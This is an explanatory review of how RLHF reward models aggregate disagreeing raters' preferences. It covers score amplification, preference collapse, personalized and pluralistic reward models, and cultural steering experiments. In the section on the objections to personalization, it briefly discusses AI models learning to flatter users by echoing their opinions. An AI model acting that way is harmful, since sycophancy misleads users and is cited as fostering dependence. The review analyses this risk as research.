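Pooling best preserves the preferences that raters share. A response that everyone prefers wins more choices and normally gets a higher score, although disagreement about other responses can change the size of the gap. But Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater if it has to build all its scores from a limited set of features. The model may misrank that pair because doing so improves its fit to more common comparisons.

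The effect of the cultural component depends on whom the developer hires. In the earlier example, 63% of people in one country and 37% in the other prefer a formal response. With equal numbers of raters from each, the learned gap is zero. If 80% of raters come from the first country, 57.8% of the choices go to the formal response and the gap is 0.31. A reward model can learn each country's preference separately if the prompt reveals the country, for example because people in the two countries write in different languages, but not if everyone writes the same prompt in English.

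A score that is the same for everybody cannot represent individual taste. If people's tastes are evenly split between two responses, both get the same score. If the split is uneven, the response most people prefer scores higher, but by a smaller margin than if everyone agreed.

The unstable component does little harm if it affects all comparisons alike. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uniform inattention shrinks all the score gaps by the same factor and preserves the ranking, but that the ranking can reverse if attention varies from pair to pair. Suppose every rater would score A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0 after reading carefully. A is very long, so raters skim it, and any comparison that includes A reflects only 30% of the true gap. A then beats B 51% of the time and C 57% of the time, while B beats C 69% of the time. B gets the higher score because it wins 59% of its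 comparisons on average and A wins 54%, even though every rater would prefer A after a careful reading. If inattentive raters also always fall back on the more familiar format, the reward model will give that format higher scores, as if familiarity were part of quality.

### Why reversals do more harm than differences of emphasis

Pooling does less harm when people differ only in how much weight they give each quality. In the earlier example, Anna gave clarity three times as much weight as detail, and Ben weighted them equally. Their average weights are 2 for clarity and 1 for detail. A reward model with these weights would sometimes make the wrong trade-off for one of them, but a response that is both clearer and more detailed is better for both, so they both benefit as a language model improves on every quality.

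Clara, who finds detail tiresome, has weights of 1 for clarity and −1 for detail. Adding her to the pool lowers the average weight on detail from 1 to 1/3. Because the average is still positive, training keeps adding detail, and each extra unit makes the responses worse for her. The harm grows with the amount of training, whereas a difference of emphasis only matters when the model has to give up some of one quality to get more of another. Such reversals do occur among people who rate AI responses. For example, a minority prefer paragraphs to lists.

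Some methods for dealing with unreliable raters would make this worse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that can assign a rater negative reliability and count that rater's choices in reverse, in order to detect and correct for people who deliberately give wrong answers. Such a model would also reverse the choices of a sincere rater whose taste was the opposite of most people's, counting each vote for less detail as a vote for more.

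### From a narrow majority to a uniform output

A small score gap can still have a large effect on what the language model writes. Let λ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point in the last step of RLHF. If training finds the best possible compromise, then

new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp(gap / λ)

The gap is the log-odds of raters' choices, so exp(gap / λ) equals (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/λ. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model would write A if it started equally likely to write A or B.

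| Share of choices for A | Score gap | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 98% |
| 53.6% (the 60/40 example) | 0.14 | 81% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% | Over 99.99% |

With the weaker penalty (λ = 0.01), a 51/49 split becomes 98/2. In the 60/40 example, the model almost always gives the response with the lower average utility. The medium-length summary, which won 50.3% of its comparisons, would make up 64% of the summaries, up from a third at the start.

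These figures are idealized. Real training stops before it reaches the best compromise, and a reward model's errors can easily exceed a gap of 0.04. But these errors don't protect people in the minority, because training amplifies a gap created by error as strongly as a real one.

Amplification is useful when disagreement is only noise. If 20% of choices are slips, it makes sense for the model to give the better response nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. But training treats stable tastes the same way. In both crowds from the earlier example, A won 81.6% of the choices, and with λ = 0.1 the model would write A more than 99.999% of the time. Nobody in the first crowd has a lasting preference for B, but 18.4% of people in the second always prefer it and would almost never get it.

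Variety can disappear even where raters have no real preference. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. It kept giving the doctor the same name, although raters probably did not care much about the name.

The starting model also affects which preferences the trained model reflects. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a response that the starting model hardly ever writes stays rare whatever raters think of it. Suppose the model initially writes B 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer B. With λ = 1, a much stronger penalty than usual, the trained model would still write B only 1.5% of the time.

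## Experiments with reward models that represent disagreement

Some newer reward models predict how much raters will disagree about a response as well as its average score, and others predict what a particular rater will choose. The second kind also provides evidence about individual taste. If knowing who the rater is improves predictions about new items, raters must differ in lasting ways.

### Contested pairs

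For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the Community Alignment team) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released only with combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters picked different winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

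The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and assigned each one or more causes. The table shows the most common.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

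In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words, and the other takes 53 to say that it depends on the person.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask anyone to judge a pair again. Responses usually differ in length even when raters agree, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. It also doesn't show that the people who chose the shorter response would do so again.

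The researchers then trained reward models and measured the probability each one assigned to the response it scored higher. For a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels, this averaged 79% on pairs where raters agreed and 80% on pairs where they were split. Training on every rater's label lowered both figures to about 67%. The model hadn't seen these pairs in training, and it evidently couldn't predict from the text which ones would divide people.

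Their alternative predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's score. The difference between two responses then follows a bell curve, and fixed cut-offs turn it into labels. A difference below 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. Suppose two pairs both have an average difference of zero:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
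|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The first pair might be near-copies, and the second might be equally good responses in very different styles. Raters forced to choose would split 50/50 on both, so the strength labels are needed to tell the pairs apart.

On MultiPref, this model could tell a contested pair from another pair about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. But both kinds of model correctly predicted which response a rater would choose 66% of the time. The new model has no information about who is choosing, so its standard deviation includes passing whims as well as taste.

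### Why choices alone can't reveal the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that a model like this can't learn both the mean and the spread from plain choices. If people's opinions of each response follow a bell curve, then

P(A over B) = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(spread A² + spread B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If A's mean is 2, B's is 1 and both spreads are 1, A wins 76% of the choices. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding 100 to both means leaves the 76% unchanged. So does multiplying every mean and spread by 10, a problem that the Bradley–Terry model avoids with its fixed noise and Zhang and colleagues avoid with their cut-offs.

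Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels, which record whether a response is above a lower and a higher threshold of quality. For example, the thresholds might be 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is 1 and the lower threshold is one spread below it, so the spread is also 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1, but the lower threshold is half a spread below it, so the spread is 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the spread, because 84% above 0 is what we would see if both were 1 or if both were 2.

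The proof is sound, but we can learn little about human taste from the experiments because the anchors came from AI judges or an existing reward model. Each response got only one verdict, so the anchors can't show how much people differ. After training on MultiPref, the anchored models picked the better response 78–82% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model. However, the anchored models were also trained on a strong judge's opinions, which the Bradley–Terry model never received. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59%, while two of the three anchored versions scored 56% and 58%.

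HelpSteer2's raters scored responses from 1 to 5, so a developer could take human anchors from those scores. But strict raters call fewer responses "good", which would widen the estimated spread without changing their choices.

### What a gain in prediction measures

The two crowds described earlier both chose response A 81.6% of the time. When the rater is unknown, the best prediction is always A, which is right 81.6% of the time. Knowing the rater doesn't improve accuracy in the first crowd, where everyone has the same taste, but raises it to 100% in the second, where each person always makes the same choice.

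A real model will capture only some of this, so its gain is a lower bound on the stable differences between people, whether cultural or personal. The measured gain can also be too high by chance. Some differences don't show up in accuracy at all. If half of raters choose A 60% of the time and the other half choose it 90% of the time, A is the best guess for everyone, so knowing which half a rater belongs to doesn't improve accuracy.

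The Vienna study of faces and paintings shows how large a gain could be. The table is again based on the assumption that each woman chooses the picture she would have rated higher.

| | Best accuracy without knowing the rater | Best accuracy knowing her taste exactly | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 75.1% | 85.0% | 9.9 points |
| Abstract art | 64.3% | 82.8% | 18.5 points |

So even for abstract art, where stable taste was mostly personal, a perfect model would gain less than 20 points. A gain of two or three points from an imperfect model is therefore not negligible.

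### A set of weights for each rater

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each rater separate weights on a shared set of features, much as Anna, Ben and Clara had different weights on clarity and detail. The model multiplies the difference between the two responses on each feature by the rater's weight, then adds the results to get the log-odds that the rater chooses A. In the earlier example, A was one point clearer than B and had two points less detail. Clara weights clarity at 1 and detail at −1, which gives log-odds of 1 + 2 = 3, so she chooses A 95% of the time. Ben weights both at 1, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, so he chooses A 27% of the time.

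The developer labels each choice with an anonymous rater ID, and the model learns the features and each rater's weights together, so nobody has to name the features. To add a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights to a few of their choices. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and reliable to solve.

Barreto and colleagues also show why the number of raters matters. Suppose m raters make n choices each. For a given model, the difference between its average error on these data and on the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

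(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here W is the variance of the model's error between choices by the same rater, and B is the variance of its average error between raters. The error runs from 0 to 1. With invented values of 0.04 for W, 0.01 for B and 5% for δ, the limits are:

| Raters | Choices per rater | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.106 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 0.105 |
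| 300 | 10 | 0.023 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.012 |

Collecting more choices from the same 30 people hardly helps, while spreading 3,000 choices over more people helps a lot. One choice per person is best under the formula, but a single choice isn't enough to estimate that person's weights, so a developer who wants to personalize has to compromise between the number of people and the number of choices from each.

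Several other models combine a shared part with a part specific to each person or group. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a model called "low-rank" because a few basic scores replace a separate reward model for each user. The paper also describes an earlier method, variational preference learning. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses weights for groups instead of individuals.

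| Model | Specific part | How it handles a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | A weight for each feature, positive or negative | Fits the weights to the person's choices |
| Low-rank | Weights on a few basic scores, never negative and adding up to 1 | Fits the weights to the person's choices |
| Variational | A list of numbers summarizing the person's past choices | Computes the list with a trained network |
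| Shared representation | Weights for each group, never negative and adding up to 1 | Uses the group's weights |

The low-rank model can represent reversed tastes only if it learns opposing basic scores, such as one that rewards detail and another that penalizes it.

### Gains on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on invented users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model learned from 60 of these users, then predicted the choices of 500 new ones. A pooled model was right 62.6% of the time.

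| Choices seen from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five or fewer choices from a user, the personalized model was less accurate than the pooled model, which ignores individual users, but with 30 choices it was 14 points more accurate. Accuracy also rose with the number of training raters. As users' tastes became more varied, the pooled model became less accurate, while the personalized model's accuracy barely changed if it had at least 32 features.

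The researchers also fitted personal weights to the features of the pooled model, which had been trained without rater IDs. With ten choices per user, this reached only 62.9%. The features that divide people apparently did not survive pooled training in a usable form, so a developer who discards the IDs may not be able to personalize the model later.

The new model and variational preference learning were about equally accurate on four simulated raters (61.6% and 61.5%). In another test, existing reward models stood in for users. The new model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, but each "user" was an average of many people's preferences.

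Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a majority and a minority and measured how well the trained language model served the minority. They compared their method, which shares features between the groups, with learning a separate reward model for each group. When the minority supplied 1% of the data in a film-review task, sharing features raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.69. On mathematics problems, sharing raised the score of a 5% minority from 0.14 to 0.29 but lowered that of a 20% minority from 0.30 to 0.27. Sharing may help most when a group has too little data of its own.

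These gains show that the methods work if people differ as the researchers assumed. In the main experiment by Barreto and colleagues, each user had a 30% chance of disliking any feature and never made an inconsistent choice. Real people are less consistent, and in Higashi's data far fewer had reversed tastes.

### Gains on real people

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used choices by 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants, keeping only pairs of responses on which five AI judges tended to disagree. The method prompts a language model to guess why a person made each choice, and keeps the explanations that lead to correct predictions. The model then writes a description of the person and uses it, along with some of their past choices, to predict their other choices.

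*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images. About 15 people rated each image, and each person rated 365 images on average. The researchers trained a model on these ratings and on two older datasets of artworks and photographs. The model learns a list of numbers for each rater. For a new person, it uses their ratings of 15 images to find the five known raters with the most similar taste, then averages those raters' numbers.

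| Test | Without the information | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: description and past choices | 53.7% | 61.6% | 7.9 points |
| PRISM: description and past choices | 52.8% | 55.2% | 2.4 points |
| PRISM: demographic facts | 52.8% | 54.1% | 1.3 points |
| Images: identity of a known rater | 71.2% | 73.1% | 2.0 points |
| Images: estimated taste of a new rater | 71.9% | 70.6% | −1.3 points |

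The first three rows use a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The margin of error is about four points each way for the Arena figures and just over one point for the PRISM figures. With a larger Llama model, demographic facts lowered accuracy slightly.

Some of the Arena gain may not be personal, because anyone's past choices also show the model what Arena users like in general. A fairer baseline would be the same model given a different user's choices. Variational preference learning was correct about 58% of the time on PRISM, but it too had learned general preferences from other participants. In a more direct comparison in PRISM-X, tuning a model on a person's own choices barely beat tuning it on everyone's.

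The two-point gain for known image raters probably understates the stable differences between them. The version without rater identities still received each person's age, gender, nationality and other details, which together can come close to identifying someone among a few hundred people.

Maerten and colleagues also looked at PAMELA image pairs on which raters disagreed. The model predicted 61.4% of these choices for known raters and 55.2% for new ones. They treat 50% as the most a model could achieve without knowing the rater. That is correct if raters split evenly on each pair, but where the split is uneven, a model that always predicted the majority choice would do better than 50%. The gain from personalization may therefore be smaller than 11 and 5 points.

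They then used the model to rewrite image prompts to suit six participants. People preferred images made for them to images made for someone else, but the published scores imply that they would choose their own only about 54% of the time.

### Why some studies find almost no gain

One reason is the number of choices per person. Personalizing helped the simulated users only after they had made more than five choices, and real people's choices are noisier. PAMELA has hundreds of ratings from each person, while the typical user in the benchmark by Ryan and colleagues supplied 22 pairs on PRISM and seven on Arena. HUMAINE, where rater profiles didn't improve predictions, has about two decisive votes per person. Few people there voted often enough to reveal their taste, so the model relied mostly on traits such as age and country, which are weak predictors of taste.

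Inconsistent choices also reduce the measured gain from personal information. Suppose each choice matches the person's usual one 80% of the time, and personal information raises a model's accuracy in predicting the usual choice from 60% to 70%. Its accuracy on the recorded choices rises only from 56% to 62%. Slider ratings have a similar problem, because two nearly equal scores count as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues excluded pairs with close scores, their model's accuracy rose to almost 80%.

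The gain from modeling individual differences also depends on what people are judging. Higashi's models gained much more for art than for faces, and Vienna's paintings left more room for a gain than its faces did. Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs that AI judges agree on, which should leave a larger share of questions of taste, so their gains may not carry over to everyday conversations.

It's easier to learn how one person differs from others when everyone has judged the same items. About 15 people rated each PAMELA image, so the model could compare a person's score with everyone else's. PRISM participants rated only their own conversations, so a model has to predict from the text alone how other people would have rated them.

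## Whose preferences pooling removes, and the proposed remedies

When a developer pools choices, four kinds of people can lose out. Some are raters who are outvoted, like the estimated 18% of Community Alignment raters who prefer paragraphs to lists. Others never had the chance to take part, so the data contain none of their choices. Some have unusual tastes and don't belong to any group that a survey would record. Finally, some, like the students who need to hear about Pell Grants, care a great deal about a question but are outnumbered by people who mildly prefer the opposite.

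### What a quota can change

An obvious remedy is a demographic quota, which fixes the share of raters from each group. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but only 5% of raters, and 80% of its members prefer response B to response A, compared with 40% of everyone else. The last column assumes that the language model starts equally likely to write A or B, and that the penalty for drifting from that starting point is λ = 0.1.

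| Group's share of raters | Choices for B | Learned gap, A minus B | How often the trained model writes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 0.32 | 4% |
| 20% | 48% | 0.08 | 31% |
| 30% | 52% | −0.08 | 69% |

A quota that matches the population helps the group a lot, but A still wins. To put B ahead, the developer would have to recruit more than 25% of raters from a group that makes up 20% of users. That would go beyond correcting a sampling error and deliberately give some people's preferences extra weight.

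The quota works here because the group's taste differs from everyone else's. If 10% of people in every group preferred B, B would get 10% of the choices whatever the mix of groups. Age, sex and education are weak predictors of a person's taste in AI responses, so quotas do little for individuals with unusual tastes. Quotas also don't help people with strong preferences, because a choice counts the same however much the rater cares.

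Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data falls. They also had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences, and trained one reward model on the pooled choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
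|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage appears as soon as one group is twice the size of the other. A developer could easily miss it, because on test data with a 10:1 mix, the model trained on that same mix would match the 69% overall accuracy of the model trained on equal groups.

### Who the raters are

Few developers publish much about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and collect data, reports that the raters for Anthropic's 2022 dataset all lived in the United States. Of these raters, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states that it works with data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over paragraphs varied with age and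 education, so a young, educated pool of raters could affect the layout of a chatbot's answers.

Screening can narrow a pool further. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment from those who provide evidence and those who have authority of their own. It places InstructGPT in the first category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If an applicant always preferred the plainer response where the researchers preferred the fuller one, and that difference decided 30% of the test pairs, she couldn't score above 70%, however carefully she read.

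*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another project that relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts. If a developer applies a quota after a screen like this, the people recruited from each group will be those who judge as the researchers do. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues told the Community Alignment raters to follow their own opinion instead of external rules.

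Switching to another reward model may not help the people whom one model represents badly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores for survey answers with the answers Americans gave. The ranking of demographic groups by how well a model matched their answers was similar for every model, so the same groups were poorly represented by all of them, at least on opinion questions.

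### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates them with an invented question about whether a city should have more car-free streets.

| Form | Response to the question | Main difficulty |
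|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism: present the range of reasonable answers | Covers expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and a poor decision gives weak views false balance |
| Steerable pluralism: follow a given perspective | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if told to | Broad labels can stereotype the people they describe |
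| Distributional pluralism: give each answer as often as a population does | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, if those are the public's shares | Somebody must choose the population, and common views come out often even if they are harmful |

(The name of the first comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)

These remedies are unnecessary for the shared component of preference, which a single score represents well. Sorensen and colleagues likewise exclude questions with a correct answer, which they define as one that people can verify or that an overwhelming majority accepts.

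Steering suits the cultural component when the answer to a question depends on the place, as with table manners. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a national survey.

Steering the model to each user works best for the personal component. Suppose 82% of users want lists and 18% want paragraphs. A model that always writes lists satisfies 82% of users. A model that matches the population, writing lists 82% of the time and paragraphs 18% of the time, satisfies a user only 0.82² + 0.18², or 70%, of the time on average. Users who like paragraphs now get them 18% of the time instead of never. If the model knows what each user likes, it can satisfy nearly everyone. Overton pluralism is better suited to opinions than to style, because a user can read three views on car-free streets in one answer but won't want the same answer twice in different layouts.

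Nothing is gained by reproducing the unstable component. A model that matched recorded choices would copy raters' slips as faithfully as their tastes.

A model can also match the preferences of a whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still match the overall 50/50 split.

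Sorensen and colleagues found that language models usually matched populations less well after alignment training. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with people's, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For Americans' answers, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, however, attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to models dropping unhelpful content and writing longer responses that combine what used to be several separate answers. Both findings could be right, because a multiple-choice question leaves no room for a response that covers several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such responses, whereas an earlier system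 needed a model for each community and another to merge their answers.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, has two stages. In the first, the developer decides how many groups to look for and starts a reward model for each. The developer assigns each rater to the group whose model best predicts her choices, trains each model on its own members' choices, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. This requires knowing which choices came from the same person, but nothing else about her. In the second stage, the developer repeatedly checks which group the language model serves worst and adjusts the language model to raise that group's score.

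When GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. The researchers then compared the trained model's responses with those of the model it started from. By the minority's standard, the trained model won 57% of the time, averaged over three tests, while a model trained on a 10:1 pool won 45% of the time. The majority did about equally well under both. But MaxMin-RLHF's reward models were trained on evenly divided raters, so a fairer comparison is with a pooled model trained on equal groups, which won 53% of the time. Each test used 50 prompts, so the four-point difference could easily be chance.

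The method can protect a minority that is distinct enough to form its own group. It still pools choices within each group, and it assigns a rater who fits neither group to the nearer one. If tastes form a continuous range, as Higashi found for figurative and abstract art, the line between groups will be somewhat arbitrary.

It's also hard to tell which group is worst off. Choices reveal only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well but make the group look much better served. The developer therefore has to set a common zero point, and where they set it can determine which group gets priority.

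Even if scores are comparable across people, some will object to training for the worst-off group. Suppose 99% of users score response X at 10 and the other 1% score it at 4, while everyone scores response Y at 5. Training for the worst-off group favors Y, even though almost everyone would be much better off with X. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that range from maximizing the average score to maximizing the minimum, so a developer can give the worst-off group extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

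### Matching the split among raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require records of who made each choice. It trains several reward models and gives each one a weight. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the reward models that score A higher should hold 70% of the total weight. When this is true of every pair, the set is "pairwise calibrated".

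The developer trains the first reward model on the raters' vote shares and measures how far its predictions are from those shares. The developer then trains the next model on the remaining error, recalculates the models' weights, and repeats the process. Each reward model is then used to train a separate language model. A chatbot can show users all the resulting answers, let them pick a model that suits them, or choose a model at random according to the weights.

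Sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that picks one response per pair could. This is easy when raters are divided. In MultiPref, the larger side averages 63% of the votes, so an even split is usually closer to the votes than a unanimous verdict, and even two models that disagreed on every pair would beat a single model. Two such models would not beat a single model on the Reddit summaries, where the larger side averages 84%, so the result there is more impressive.

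Pairwise calibration gives outvoted raters influence in proportion to their numbers, whether or not they belong to a recognized group. But Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different populations could have produced the same votes. Suppose half of users want short, casual responses, half want long, formal ones, and everyone cares more about length than tone. Every pair of responses then splits users 50/50. Two reward models, one favoring short, formal responses and the other long, casual ones, would together match all those splits, but neither would give any user the combination they want.

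The method also counts raters without measuring how much they care, so it doesn't help a minority with strong preferences when a majority with mild ones outvotes them. Developers can also remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can reduce accuracy, and see it as a way to exclude extreme views, though the same test would exclude a harmless but very unusual taste.

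### Keeping a country's differences

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a reward model for each country. Their method, SCPO, starts with a global reward model trained on broad preference data. They use this global model to score response pairs judged by PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Australia.

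SCPO first discards pairs where the global model already favors the participant's choice, since these reveal little that is specific to the country. It then gives each remaining pair a weight. In the basic version, the weight is

min(exp(global score of chosen response − global score of rejected response), 1)

A pair gets a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the participant's choice 0.5 lower than the alternative, but only 0.05 if it scores the choice 3 lower. SCPO therefore learns mostly from mild departures from the global model. Oh and colleagues argue that a large disagreement is more likely to be an error. But a population that firmly rejects the global view would also produce large disagreements, so the method discounts some of the strongest cultural differences along with the errors.

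The table shows how often each reward model predicted participants' choices, averaged over the seven countries.

| | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, unchanged | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all the country's choices | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| SCPO, best version in the main tests | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The gain over ordinary training is 1.3 points for one model and almost nothing for the other, although the first model gained nearly seven points for Mexico. Choosing pairs with the global model's help worked better than keeping a random selection of the same size (63.7% against 60.3% in a separate test).

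On the choices that contradicted the global model, the tuned OpenAssistant version was right 29% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training, so it still misses most of what makes a country's choices distinctive. Oh and colleagues don't aim for a high figure on these choices, because a version that got 63% of them right was right only 47% of the time overall.

It's also unclear how much of this is cultural. Only one person judged each PRISM conversation, so a choice that contradicts the global model could reflect a national preference, an individual taste or a mistake. If preferences for AI responses vary in the same way as preferences for the smells that Arshamian and colleagues tested, most such choices are personal or unstable. To show that a Chilean reward model had learned something about Chile, researchers would need to find that it predicts Chileans' choices better than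 a Mexican model does.

Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country. Their data are also in English, so Chileans and Mexicans who don't use English are missing from their own countries' models.

### Personalization

Personalization fits a reward model to each user's own choices. It is the only one of these remedies designed for individuals with unusual tastes. It also lets people the developer never recruited contribute once they start using the product. Because a user's choices affect only the responses she gets, many people with mild preferences can't outvote her strong one.

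*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two ways to personalize reward models. One gives each person separate weights on shared features, as Barreto and colleagues do, and the other trains a reward model for each cluster of similar people. A cluster provides more data than one person does, but its reward model averages away the differences between members. Even fully personal weights leave some averaging, because the shared features may not describe what an unusual user cares about, and the system must treat a new user much like everybody else.

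One objection is that personalization rewards flattery. People often choose responses that agree with them, and a model trained on one person's choices can learn which opinions to echo. This may do harm. According to the title of a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence" (cited in *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026).

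But pooling doesn't prevent this. If most raters like flattery, a pooled reward model will reward it for everyone, including people who find it irritating. A personalized model can at least avoid flattering those people. The danger is greatest when the system personalizes its opinions or its account of the facts, and much smaller when it only adjusts length and layout, where raters show some of their clearest differences.

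A related objection is that personalization could entrench people's views. Halpern and colleagues list stronger biases, echo chambers and polarization among its risks, which is partly why they keep their sets of reward models small. A system that has learned a user likes car-free streets might stop mentioning the case against them. It would predict her preferences well, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that this is different from representing the range of views in a population. A developer could address the objection by having the system present several views on contested questions, whatever the user's past choices.

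Personalization removes one incentive to be dishonest, because a user who exaggerates to her own model mainly distorts the responses she gets. When many people share one model, a rater can gain influence by exaggerating, as some people do when they leave extreme reviews online. This is a problem for methods that ask raters how strongly they feel. Park and colleagues address it with a system of charges designed to make honest answers each rater's best strategy.

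### Cultural labels and personal wishes

A developer who has no record of a user's past choices might rely on the user's country instead. Borah and colleagues tested what language models do when a custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one scenario, someone wants to start eating while the food is hot, but an Indian custom is to wait for the host, and the model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

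The answers depended heavily on the model. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model almost always followed the custom, while a small Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini were the most willing to allow the preference. Models also favored custom more in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones, and they gave people less freedom to depart from custom in their own country than abroad. A user labeled "Indian" might therefore get advice to conform in India when a visitor would not.

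People showed a different pattern. Borah and colleagues asked 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least about their own country. They may see more exceptions to customs they know well. (The published numbers don't quite fit together, since 200 people answering two questions about seven scenarios each would give 2,800 judgments, and the paper reports 4,098.)

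Still, the country where a scenario took place was the strongest predictor of whether participants followed the custom, while age and gender had small, nonsignificant effects. A label can therefore improve a guess about the average answer but still lead to a wrong guess about a particular person.

Giving the models a participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help them match people's answers. The match improved for OLMo and Qwen, worsened for DeepSeek and changed little for the others. The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divided people, with a correlation of at most 0.24. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

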